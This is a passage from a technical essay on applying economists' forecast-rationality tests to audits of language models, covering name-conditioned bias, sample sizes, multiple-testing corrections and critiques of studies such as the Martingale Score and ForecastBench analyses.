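In both studies the researchers observed $Z$ rather than assigned it, so $Z$ may be correlated with another cause of the forecast errors. Iran and Venezuela, for example, seldom vote with the United States, and both export oil. Oil prices were rising in 2003 and 2004, and growth exceeded the IMF's forecast by 1.2 percentage points in Iran in 2003 and by 10.2 in Venezuela in 2004. In a regression, the effect of an oil boom can easily look like political bias against these countries. Country constants don't remove this effect, because they account only for what stays the same from year to year, and oil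 prices changed.

The study of American economists is much less exposed to this problem because many people forecast the same number at the same time. *Partisan Professionals*, a study of credit rating analysts, also calls for comparing people of different parties on the same task in the same environment. The equivalent test for the IMF would be whether its forecasts for friendly countries are higher than another institution's forecasts for the same countries and years. Errors caused by an unexpected oil boom would then cancel out.

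The remaining explanation must be something that differs between the parties and changes with the president. Beliefs about policy are more plausible than inside knowledge. Republican economists may have better contacts in a Republican administration, but good information should make their forecasts more accurate, not higher on average. Lakdawala and his colleagues used Google search data to measure when tax cuts were in the news, and found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic at those times. They conclude that Republicans expect a larger boost to growth from tax cuts than Democrats do.

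If that is right, party affiliation predicts the errors without causing them. Someone who believes in tax cuts may register as a Republican for that reason, and changing the registration wouldn't change the forecast. This doesn't affect an efficiency test, because the forecaster knew their own party and the president's, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to remove the bias. The same problem arises with records of real conversations, because different kinds of users ask about different topics. A researcher running an experiment with a language model can avoid it by assigning names to questions at random.

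### When one kind of error costs more

Another objection, which random assignment doesn't answer, is that a forecaster may have good reason to be wrong on average. Dreher and colleagues found that the IMF underpredicted inflation in countries with fixed exchange rates. A forecast of high inflation might set off a run on such a currency, so the IMF may prefer to err on the low side. Dreher and colleagues concede that IMF staff may instead have had too much faith in fixed rates. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* models a less respectable motive, with a forecaster who weighs the chance to sway a referendum against a reputation for honesty.

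Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out what such preferences do to the tests. In one version of their model, the forecaster minimizes squared errors, but with a weight of $\alpha$ on forecasts that are too low and $1 - \alpha$ on forecasts that are too high. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the usual squared error. Otherwise the best forecast satisfies

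$$E[e \mid Z] = (1 - 2\alpha)\,E[\,|e| \mid Z\,],$$

so the average error is a fixed fraction of the average size of the errors.

Suppose a model believes that a claim has a 75% chance of being true, and that erring on the high side is twice as bad as erring on the low side ($\alpha = 1/3$). If it states $p$, its expected cost is

$$0.75(1-p)^2 + 2 \times 0.25\,p^2.$$

An honest report of 75% has an expected loss of 0.328. The loss is lowest, at 0.300, when $p = 0.60$, so the model should report 60%. Over many such claims its errors will average +0.15, and an ordinary test will reject efficiency even though the model has used its information perfectly. Every rationality test therefore also tests the loss function that the researcher assumed.

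The formula also shows two ways a false $c$ can arise. The forecaster may weigh errors differently for different groups, for instance by being more cautious with Ben than with Anna. Or the weights may be the same for everyone, but errors are typically larger in one group, perhaps because that group asks harder questions. Elliott and colleagues recommend also regressing the absolute errors on $Z$ to see how exposed a result is to this second problem.

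A fixed difference in how much forecasters mind errors in each direction fits the partisan gap poorly. Suppose that Democrats mind forecasting too low and too high equally, while Republicans mind forecasting too low about a third more than too high. Under Republican presidents, when Republicans missed by 3.16 points on average, this would produce the observed gap of 0.44 points. Under Democratic presidents, when they missed by 1.50 points on average, it would produce a gap of about 0.21 points, but the observed gap was 0.04. To explain both gaps, the Republicans' preferences would have to change with the president.

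The objection has more force in other data. Elliott and colleagues examined 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which doesn't tell its participants what kind of error to avoid. Ninety of them had predicted too little growth on average. Close to 30% failed a test of rationality that assumed symmetric loss, at the 5% level. When the test allowed asymmetric loss, only about 5% failed, as chance alone would produce, and a modest asymmetry was enough to get this result. But many of the forecasters had few observations, and a test with a free parameter has little power in small samples, so these passes are weak evidence of rationality. An inefficient forecaster can also pass a rationality test if a misuse of information and an asymmetric loss cancel out.

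With a language model, the researcher can reduce the problem by asking for a probability instead of a recommendation, because a recommendation also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a needless trip to the doctor, the trip is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. For a user who lives far away and finds the trip twice as bad, the threshold is 18%. A model that puts the probability of illness at 12% for both users should recommend the trip only to the first, but it should still report the same probability for both. The researcher can also state in the prompt that answers will be graded with the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities.

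If its training penalized some errors more than others, the model may state a probability that differs from its actual estimate. An audit of its answers then can't distinguish this caution from poor use of information. But if the model states 75% to Anna and 60% to Ben for the same claim, that is hidden conditioning even if caution is the reason.

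## A worked audit of a model: sample sizes and multiple tests

Suppose a researcher asks a language model many yes/no questions and tosses a coin each time to decide whether the user's name is Anna or Ben. Let $q$ be the true probability of a yes (for a settled fact, the share of true claims among those the model can't tell apart), and let $z$ be +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben. The model's forecast is

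$$p = q + \delta z.$$

Apart from the effect of the name, this forecaster is perfect. With $\delta = 0.05$, Anna gets a probability ten percentage points higher than Ben, and with $\delta = 0.01$ the gap is two points. In all the calculations below, $q$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 0.04).

### Three tests of the same model

If the researcher doesn't look at the names, the only available check is the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of outcomes on forecasts. Its slope is the covariance of $Y$ and $p$ divided by the variance of $p$. The coin toss makes the name unrelated to the question and the outcome, so the covariance is just $\text{Var}(q)$, while the name adds $\delta^2$ to the variance of the forecasts:

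$$\beta = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \delta^2}.$$

For the ten-point gap the slope is 0.04/0.0425, or 0.941, and for the two-point gap it is 0.9975. The name makes the forecasts vary more than they should, which looks like slight overconfidence. (In the earlier table of 400 answers the slope was exactly 1, because each group's forecasts were also too close together and the two faults cancelled.)

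A researcher who does look at the names can regress the errors on them. The error is

$$Y - p = (Y - q) - \delta z,$$

and $Y - q$ averages zero whatever the name, so the coefficient on $z$ is $-\delta$. Adding the forecast to the regression doesn't change this, because someone who knows both $p$ and $z$ can work out the true probability as $p - \delta z$.

The paired-prompt test asks each question under both names and subtracts:

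$$(q + \delta) - (q - \delta) = 2\delta.$$

The true probability drops out, and the outcome never enters.

### How many questions each test needs

A test at the 5% level detects an effect 80% of the time if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance and 0.84 allow for bad luck. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions $n$, so

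$$n = 7.85 \times \left(\frac{\text{noise per question}}{\text{effect}}\right)^2.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of this kind for comparing two models on the same questions. The formula also works for comparing one model's answers under two names.

For the error regression, the noise comes from the outcomes. A yes/no outcome has a variance of $q(1-q)$, which averages $0.5 - 0.29 = 0.21$ here, so the standard deviation is 0.458. With an effect of 0.05, the formula gives 659 questions. For the paired test, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the same as the effect, $n$ is 7.85, or 8 questions. For the slope, the effect is $1 - 0.941 = 0.059$, and the noise is the standard deviation of the residuals (0.461) divided by that of the forecasts (0.206), which is 2.24.

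| Test | Needs true answers | Questions for a 10-point gap | Questions for a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, name unseen | Yes | about 11,300 | about 6.6 million |
| Errors regressed on the name | Yes | about 660 | about 16,500 |
| Paired prompts | No | 8 | about 196 |

The paired test uses two answers per question, so it needs 16 answers for the larger gap and 392 for the smaller one. With only eight questions, the normal approximation is a little optimistic, and a $t$-test would need ten. When the gap shrinks by a factor of five, the paired test and the error regression need 25 times as many questions. The slope test needs nearly 600 times as many because the slope depends on $\delta^2$.

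Even a researcher with 11,000 questions should not use the slope to look for hidden conditioning, because random variation between repeated answers also lowers it. If that variation accounts for all of the 0.10 standard deviation in the paired differences, the noise in each answer has a variance of 0.005, twice the 0.0025 that the name adds for a ten-point gap. The slope would then be 0.89 if the name had no effect and 0.84 if it did.

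The true answers add so much noise because each one is either 0 or 1, even when the probability is 0.7. The variance of the outcomes is 21 times that of the paired differences (0.21 against 0.01). The error regression also compares different questions, half of them asked under each name, which multiplies the required sample size by another four. Together these two factors explain the ratio of 84 between the sample sizes.

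Forecasting tournaments have the same problem with noise. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Even a lead of 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024 was not significant, although a lead of 11.3 points in the previous quarter was.

Noise in the answers is easier to reduce, because the researcher can ask again. If the 0.10 is all random variation between answers, asking each question five times under each name and averaging cuts the number of questions needed to detect a two-point gap from 196 to about 40. The total number of answers stays about the same, so this helps mainly when good questions are scarce. Repetition doesn't reduce variation that arises because the name matters more on some questions than on others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all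 the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between answers is usually the larger of these two sources. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models falls from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 when researchers pair the questions and average repeated answers.

Miller advises against solving this problem by setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero, even though that would take less computation. Doing so changes the behavior under study and can turn random variation into permanent differences between questions. For example, if a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, zero temperature rounds each chance to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions.

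### When the true answers are still needed

Eight questions are enough to detect a paired difference of ten points, but that difference doesn't show which answer is wrong or who gets the worse forecasts. To test with 80% power whether Anna's forecasts are off by five points on average, the researcher needs about 660 questions with known answers, roughly eighty times as many.

An auditor also needs the answers when the context is informative, as a patient's age is in a diagnosis, because the paired difference alone can't show whether the model gives the context the right weight.

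Records of real conversations are a third case. Each question comes from one user, often after a long exchange that the researcher can't reassign to another user. The researcher can therefore use only the error regression, which has large samples but lacks the protection of random assignment.

### Effects that cancel

So far the name has moved every answer in the same direction. Suppose instead that Anna's name raises the probability by ten points on half of the questions and lowers it by ten points on the other half. The average paired difference and the coefficient in the error regression are then both zero, however many questions the researcher asks. The slope would still fall to 0.941, because it depends on the square of $\delta$, but detecting the fall takes 11,000 questions.

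Testing the spread of the differences is far more efficient. The researcher asks each question twice under the same name to measure how much the answers vary when the name doesn't change. If that variance is 0.01, the shifts of ten points in either direction raise the variance between names to $0.01 + 0.10^2 = 0.02$. Detecting this doubling takes roughly 65 questions. Shifts of two points raise the variance by only 4%, and the test then needs about 20,000 questions.

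An interaction test does much better if the researcher can guess where the sign changes. Suppose the name raises the probability on medical questions and lowers it on legal ones. Comparing the average paired difference between the two topics takes 8 questions in total for ten-point shifts and 196 for two-point shifts, the same numbers as when all shifts go one way. But a researcher who doesn't know where the sign changes might try splitting by topic, length, difficulty and a dozen other features, and some splits may look significant by chance.

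### Ten p-values

An audit of ten pairs of names on four topics, with three prompt wordings and two models, involves 240 tests. If names had no effect, about twelve of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Even ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests and a 5% level, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how the tests are related.

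The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with $0.05 \times k/10$, and finds the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below this limit. That test and all those with smaller p-values count as findings.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni finding | Benjamini-Hochberg finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
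| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No | No |

Six of these made-up p-values are below 0.05. Two remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, and four remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The third-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold but is still significant because the fourth meets its threshold.

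Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, to 5%. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones. The method suits a search through many names for a few worth studying further. For a public claim about a single name, Bonferroni is the safer choice, and the larger sample it requires is usually manageable. With 20 tests, it raises the number of questions needed for 80% power by a factor of 1.9, from 196 to about 373 for a two-point gap in the paired test.

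Both corrections depend on which tests the researcher counts together. For example, *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a 2026 study of how models treat different users, applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the words that differ within each comparison, but not across its nine subject areas, its models and its measures. It therefore treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive, which is reasonable.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, were stricter. They sent five models 40,726 requests to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients that were identical except for the name. They fixed the main test before collecting data and corrected for all 36 planned comparisons together, after which none remained statistically significant.

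A result like that means little unless the audit could have detected an effect. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the rankings. Their method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the smaller estimate was not distinguishable from zero. They also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a margin chosen beforehand. An earlier study had reported that models rated applicants with Black-sounding names 0.090 points higher on a five-point scale. The new estimate was 0.047, with an upper bound of 0.084, which narrowly rules out an advantage of the published size but not a smaller one.

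### A thousand answers to twenty questions

Suppose a researcher has only 20 questions and asks each one 50 times under both names. This gives 1,000 paired differences with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the usual formula puts the standard error at $0.10/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.3 percentage points. But answers to the same question have something in common. If a fifth of the variance comes from the name mattering differently on different questions, the correct standard error is

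$$\sqrt{\frac{0.002}{20} + \frac{0.008}{1000}} = 0.0104,$$

or about one point. The extra answers shrink the second term but not the first. A researcher who treats the 1,000 differences as independent will report a significant effect about 55% of the time when the average effect over all such questions is zero.

A researcher can fix this by averaging the answers to each question, then testing the 20 averages. The smaller standard error is correct if the researcher cares only about those 20 questions, but that is rarely the aim. Clustered standard errors make the same correction for groups of related questions. In Miller's calculations for DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

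Larger datasets don't remove the problem. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses about two billion data points, and averages them for each person or other entity before any test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases for the same reason. It also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, and every audit could copy this test.

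Prompt wording also creates clusters. If an audit uses only one wording, the peculiarities of that wording can affect all its answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied evaluations in which a model grades text. Standard errors that ignored the choice of wording and grading model were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. The uncorrected confidence intervals also missed the true value more often as the sample grew, because more data made them narrower without reducing the error from the choice of wording.

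### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Some multiple testing comes from analysis choices that don't appear in the list of tests. The researcher may drop refusals or count them as 50%, use probabilities or log-odds, and define the groups in several ways. Each choice can be reasonable and still change the result.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a popular calibration test, sorts forecasts into bins and compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each. Its result can depend heavily on how the bins are formed. In *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) applied it to recalibrated forecasts of credit card defaults by 6,000 customers in Taiwan, using 80 reasonable ways of forming the bins. The p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91, and 24 of the 80 were below 0.05. With twelve bins of roughly equal size, changing only how tied forecasts were handled produced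 the whole range. Language models tend to give round numbers, so their forecasts also have many ties.

Henzi and colleagues propose a test without bins. It rarely gives false alarms (at most 1% of the time in their simulations, at a nominal level of 5%), but it has less power. The easier protection is to choose the main analysis before seeing the results and report the others as checks.

Checks on an audit also need care. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit with reworded instructions, and the ratings seemed to shift against applicants with Black-sounding names by 0.32 points. But in that smaller sample, the groups had received different applications. On the applications the groups had in common, the rewording made a difference of only 0.01 points.

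### Why the largest effect shrinks

Selecting significant results also inflates the estimated size of an effect. If the true gap is two points and a paired test with 50 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, an estimate in the right direction must exceed 2.8 points to be significant. Every significant estimate in that direction is therefore too large. Such estimates occur about 29% of the time and average 3.7 points, nearly twice the true gap.

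Picking the largest of many estimates has a similar result. If none of 20 names has any effect, the largest estimate will still be above three points in either direction about half the time. A researcher who wants to know the size of a name's effect should therefore measure it again on new questions.

Checking findings on a second set of questions also catches false alarms. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search for features of questions that predict a model's mistakes. To count false reports, the study shuffled the mistakes 50,000 times, which removed any real association. On one benchmark, the search still found a feature in 9.8% of the shuffles. The figure fell to 3.7% when a finding also had to hold up on questions the search had not used.

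### Thirty-seven prompts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small changes to a prompt make models better forecasters. Most of these problems arise in its experiment. Four models answered 100 questions about events in late 2024 with a plain control prompt and with 37 variants. One variant asked for the historical frequency of similar events, and another promised a tip. The measure was the variant's Brier score minus the control's for the same model and question, so negative numbers are improvements.

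In simple $t$-tests, 11 of the 37 prompts differed from the control at the 5% level, nine for the better and two for the worse. Chance alone would produce about two such differences. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, five remained significant, three for the better and two for the worse.

The $t$-tests treat up to 391 differences per prompt as independent, but these differences come from only 100 questions, and the four models' forecasts for each question are scored against the same outcome. The best prompt, which asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, improved the Brier score by 0.019, with a $t$-statistic of −3.3. If the four models had reacted identically to each question, the statistic would have been only about −1.6. The correct value is probably between these two.

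Every comparison also uses the same control forecasts. If the control happened to do badly on these 100 questions, most of the variants would look good by comparison. Of the 37 variants, 27 did better than the control, some by a tiny margin. The 37 tests are therefore far from independent.

Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, a mixed model that accounts for differences between questions and between models. After correction for multiple tests, only two prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. Under one, the model had to reason in explicit Bayesian steps, and under the other it had to propose several answers and select the best. They raised the Brier score by 0.030 and 0.033 respectively, compared with a typical score of about 0.21.

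The p-values in the published table were evidently adjusted twice. For the best prompt, the table lists 0.128 before adjustment and 0.774 after it. But the test statistic of −2.563 corresponds to a p-value of 0.010, and the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment for the third-smallest of 37 p-values gives $0.010 \times 37/3$, or about 0.128. The conclusion doesn't change, since 0.128 is also above 0.05.

More importantly, the mixed model's 37 estimates average almost exactly zero, while the plain differences from the control average −0.005. The estimates therefore seem to be relative to the average prompt, not the control. This removes the chance error in the control's score that affects every plain difference, but it would also hide a real benefit common to most of the prompts. The evidence that the two bad prompts do harm is convincing either way, but it is still unclear whether any of the others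 helps a little.

The follow-up experiment combined the prompts that had looked best and added two models. Asking for the historical frequency and asking for step-by-step reasoning had each improved the Brier score by 0.016, but combining them improved it by only 0.007. In the $t$-tests, none of the 18 new prompts differed significantly from the control after correction. Selecting the best-looking prompts would produce this kind of shrinkage, although the instructions may also have interfered with each other. The follow-up used the same 100 questions, so any luck in the choice of questions carried over, and new questions might have shown even smaller effects.

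### 527 forecasters against the market

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the forecasters see a recent market price with each one. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. Across all questions, a test of the hypothesis that the two are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The institute sensibly described this as more consistent with parity than with a win for Cassi, but a test with too little power can also give a high p-value. The institute would need an equivalence test like Vohra and Ravikiran's to establish parity.

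Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether anyone on ForecastBench beats the market price. Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from each forecaster's and resampled the questions 2,000 times to measure the uncertainty. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 442 of the 527 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

Without correction for multiple tests, two entries were significantly better than the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's ($p = 0.004$), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower ($p = 0.017$). Dominus estimates that 90 entries could plausibly be as good as the market. If all 90 were exactly as good, about two would appear significantly better by luck, which matches the number that did.

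However, the verdict depends on which tests are grouped together. Dominus appears to have tested the two directions separately. A lone winner would then need a p-value below $0.05/527$, or 0.000095, to count as better than the market. With 2,000 resamples the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, so the method could only find no winners or at least six. If the 527 tests had been two-sided and corrected as a single family, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the Benjamini-Hochberg limit to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. But a 5% false discovery rate among some 440 findings allows for about 22 false ones, and the two winners could easily be among them, so testing the directions separately is better for judging whether anyone beats the market.

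Dominus also argues that the two p-values need no correction, because other people had publicly named both entries before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, though their result comes from only 57 questions. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard. The leaderboard uses largely the same questions as the new test, so Cassi's lead over the market is probably inflated. Measuring by how much requires questions that were still open in July.

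## Predictable belief changes: during reasoning and after a user's opinion

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability they would give can change on the way. Economists' tests of forecast revisions, which don't need the true answers, apply to these changes. If a model starts at 70% and uses its information well, its final figure should average 70%. (An ideal reasoner would have thought everything through before giving the 70%. For a limited one, the result of further thought is as hard to foresee as news.)

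### The Martingale Score

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' beliefs have this property. They fitted

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a step of reasoning and $\Delta b$ is the change during that step. The Martingale Score is the estimate of $\beta_1$, which is zero for a Bayesian. A score of 0.10 means that a prior ten points higher goes with a change one point higher, so beliefs drift further in the direction they already leaned. He and colleagues call this "belief entrenchment". Nordhaus's test had the previous revision on the right-hand side instead of the prior.

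The questions came from three domains. Some were forecasting questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting exchange Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post strong opinions and invite counterarguments. For the rest, the model decided whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step alone or debated a copy of themselves. They did so with no system prompt, with one telling them to consider that they might be wrong, and with one telling them to argue only for their existing belief.

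When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The slopes averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. When the models debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes was significant and 12 were negative. The system prompts made little difference overall, with average slopes of 0.072 for the self-critical prompt, 0.075 for no system prompt and 0.082 for the one-sided prompt.

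The one-sided prompt was partly a check on the method, since it ought to produce entrenchment. It did in forecasting, where GPT-4o's slope rose from 0.002 to 0.090. But for the conference papers, three of the six models had negative slopes under this prompt, two of them significantly, possibly because one-sided reasoning pushed beliefs about nearly every paper towards the same verdict. If every belief falls towards zero, the highest ones fall furthest and the slope is negative, even though the reasoning is as biased as before.

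He and colleagues also found that setups with scores further from zero had worse (higher) Brier scores in forecasting. With step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score was just under 0.25 at a score of zero and above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers didn't establish the link for conference papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to judge accuracy against.

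Entrenchment of this size would by itself reduce accuracy only modestly. The slopes are per step, and a large subset of the data had about 6.5 recorded beliefs per problem, or five to six steps. If a slope of 0.037 applies at each step, the spread of the beliefs grows by about 22%. For calibrated priors with a standard deviation of 20 points, this adds only 0.002 to the Brier score. If the priors were instead overconfident, with a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope of 0.5, it would add about 0.011. The correlation may therefore also reflect other weaknesses of the same setups, even though it persists after controls for the model, prompt, domain and style of reasoning.

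### Noise in the prior and the role of the judge

The regression has a flaw that matters for anyone who wants to reuse it. The prior appears on both sides, once by itself and once, with a minus sign, in the change. Suppose the measured prior is too high by chance. The change from it then looks too low, so high priors seem to go with falls. If the true priors have variance $V$, the measurement noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and the true slope is $M$, the measured slope is on average

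$$\frac{MV - \sigma^2}{V + \sigma^2}.$$

If the priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has one of 5 points, a perfect Bayesian gets a slope of −0.059, and an entrenched model with a true slope of 0.10 gets 0.035. This noise can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, but it may have hidden some entrenchment. A simple remedy is to measure the prior twice in separate calls, using one reading to compute the change and the other as the explanatory variable. The remaining error shrinks the slope slightly but no longer pulls it below zero.

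A second problem works in the opposite direction. He and colleagues used a separate judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, to estimate the reasoning model's beliefs, rather than asking the reasoning model itself. The judge read the whole chain of reasoning and filled in a probability for a blank first entry, which served as the prior, and another after each step. The prompt told the judge to use only the steps up to that point, but the later steps were already in its input.

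If the judge doesn't fully ignore the later steps, the slope of change on prior will be positive even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose the true prior is $p$, the true change is $u$, and a fraction $\lambda$ of the change leaks into the measured prior. The measured prior is then $p + \lambda u$ and the measured change is $(1-\lambda)u$, so both contain $u$. If $p$ has a standard deviation of 20 points, $u$ has one of 10 points, and a fifth of the change leaks, a perfect Bayesian gets a slope of 0.04, which is about the average slope in forecasting. Nobody knows how large the leak was, but an auditor can avoid it by showing the judge one more step in each call.

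The judge, GPT-4o, also gives its own belief, because it is prompted to give its assessment "as an independent third-party observer". So the score measures whether a model's reasoning moves GPT-4o further in the direction it already leaned. A Bayesian judge that knew how one-sided the reasoning tends to be would discount it, and its slope would be zero whatever the tested model wrote. The slopes may partly reflect how easily reasoning shifts GPT-4o's beliefs.

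Three other models' beliefs correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two human raters, who each covered about 20 problems, at 0.88 and 0.72. But these correlations only measure agreement about the level of belief, and the raters could share the same leak because they followed the same procedure.

### Adding a context variable

The score has no term for the user, but adding one is easy:

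$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \gamma Z + \varepsilon.$$

If a Bayesian model knew $Z$, such as the name on the account, when it formed its prior, then $\gamma = 0$. This is true even if $Z$ is relevant, because the prior should already account for it. It is also true in records of real conversations, although a nonzero $\gamma$ there could come from the conversation's topic instead of the name.

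The test needs far fewer questions than an outcome test. If belief changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 785 questions split between the two names give 80% power to detect a two-point difference in the average change. The regression of errors on the name needed about 16,500.

However, the test only detects influence that grows or fades during the reasoning. If the model starts at 70% for Anna and 60% for Ben and stays there, $\gamma$ is zero. If it starts at those values and ends at 65% for both, $\gamma$ is −0.10 because the reasoning removed the effect of the name. A paired-prompt test of the final answers is still needed to show whether any effect remains.

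Noise in the prior can also create a false $\gamma$. Suppose Anna's priors are ten points higher than Ben's and no beliefs change. With 5 points of noise, as above, the regression predicts that high priors will fall. Anna's don't fall, so the regression gives her a $\gamma$ of about +0.006. If the researcher assigned the names at random, it is better to leave the prior out of the regression and compare the average changes, because the noise averages zero in both groups.

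### Numerical forecasts

Economists usually test for over- and underreaction with a regression of errors on revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, made it popular. If $F_{t-1}$ and $F_t$ are successive forecasts of the same outcome $x$, the regression is

$$x - F_t = a + b\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + u.$$

A positive $b$ means that after an upward revision, the outcome tends to be higher than the revised forecast, so the forecaster underreacted. A negative $b$ means the forecaster overreacted. Forecasts averaged across many people tend to give a positive $b$, while individual forecasters' forecasts often give a negative one.

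*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this regression on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model saw 40 values of an artificial series and forecast the next two, round after round. Each value was a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus a random shock. When $\rho = 0$, past values don't help predict the next one, and when $\rho = 1$, the best forecast is the latest value. The slopes were all negative and significant, from −0.456 at $\rho = 0$ to −0.260 at $\rho = 1$, and the pattern matched that of human participants.

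Here too, noise pushes the slope down, because the current forecast appears with a minus sign in the error and a plus sign in the revision. Suppose a forecaster is ideal except that each forecast contains independent noise, whose variance is $k$ times that of the shocks. The slope is then

$$b = \frac{-k}{\rho^2 + 2k}.$$

At $\rho = 0$ this slope is −0.5 for any amount of noise, because an ideal forecaster would never revise, so every revision is noise. As $\rho$ rises, the slope moves towards zero. Noise alone can therefore produce the pattern that Gao and colleagues interpret as overreaction, and it plausibly explains most of the observed slope at $\rho = 0$. To produce a slope of −0.26 at $\rho = 1$, the noise would need a standard deviation nearly three quarters that of the shocks, which seems too much for a model that only has to repeat the latest value.

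When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ideal forecasts, the slopes shrank to between −0.073 and −0.027 and were no longer significant. Such training would reduce both noise and overreaction, so this result doesn't show which was present before fine-tuning.

A better approach is to put the forecast only on the left-hand side, where independent noise causes no bias. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the same kind of series and regressed the forecast for $s$ steps ahead on the latest value:

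$$F_t x_{t+s} = c + \hat\rho^{\,s} x_t + u.$$

This gives the "perceived persistence" $\hat\rho$, the value of $\rho$ that the forecasts imply. It is an efficiency test in another form, since regressing the forecast errors on the latest value would give a slope of $\rho^s - \hat\rho^{\,s}$.

The one-step forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one. Those of the smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low, as people's forecasts do. When Bini and colleagues told the large models the form of the process, the models' forecasts became more biased. The same information had made no difference to people in an earlier study.

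At five steps ahead, the large models also perceived too much persistence. But the scale exaggerates this result, because $\hat\rho$ is the fifth root of the regression coefficient. Suppose a series has $\rho = 0$ and the forecast moves by 0.01 for each one-unit change in the latest value. The perceived persistence is then 0.40, but the forecast is off by only 0.5 when the latest value is 50 above average.

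The larger models also did well on ten classic questions about beliefs, such as whether people neglect base rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Prompting the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only 3.3 percentage points. All of these models are several generations old.

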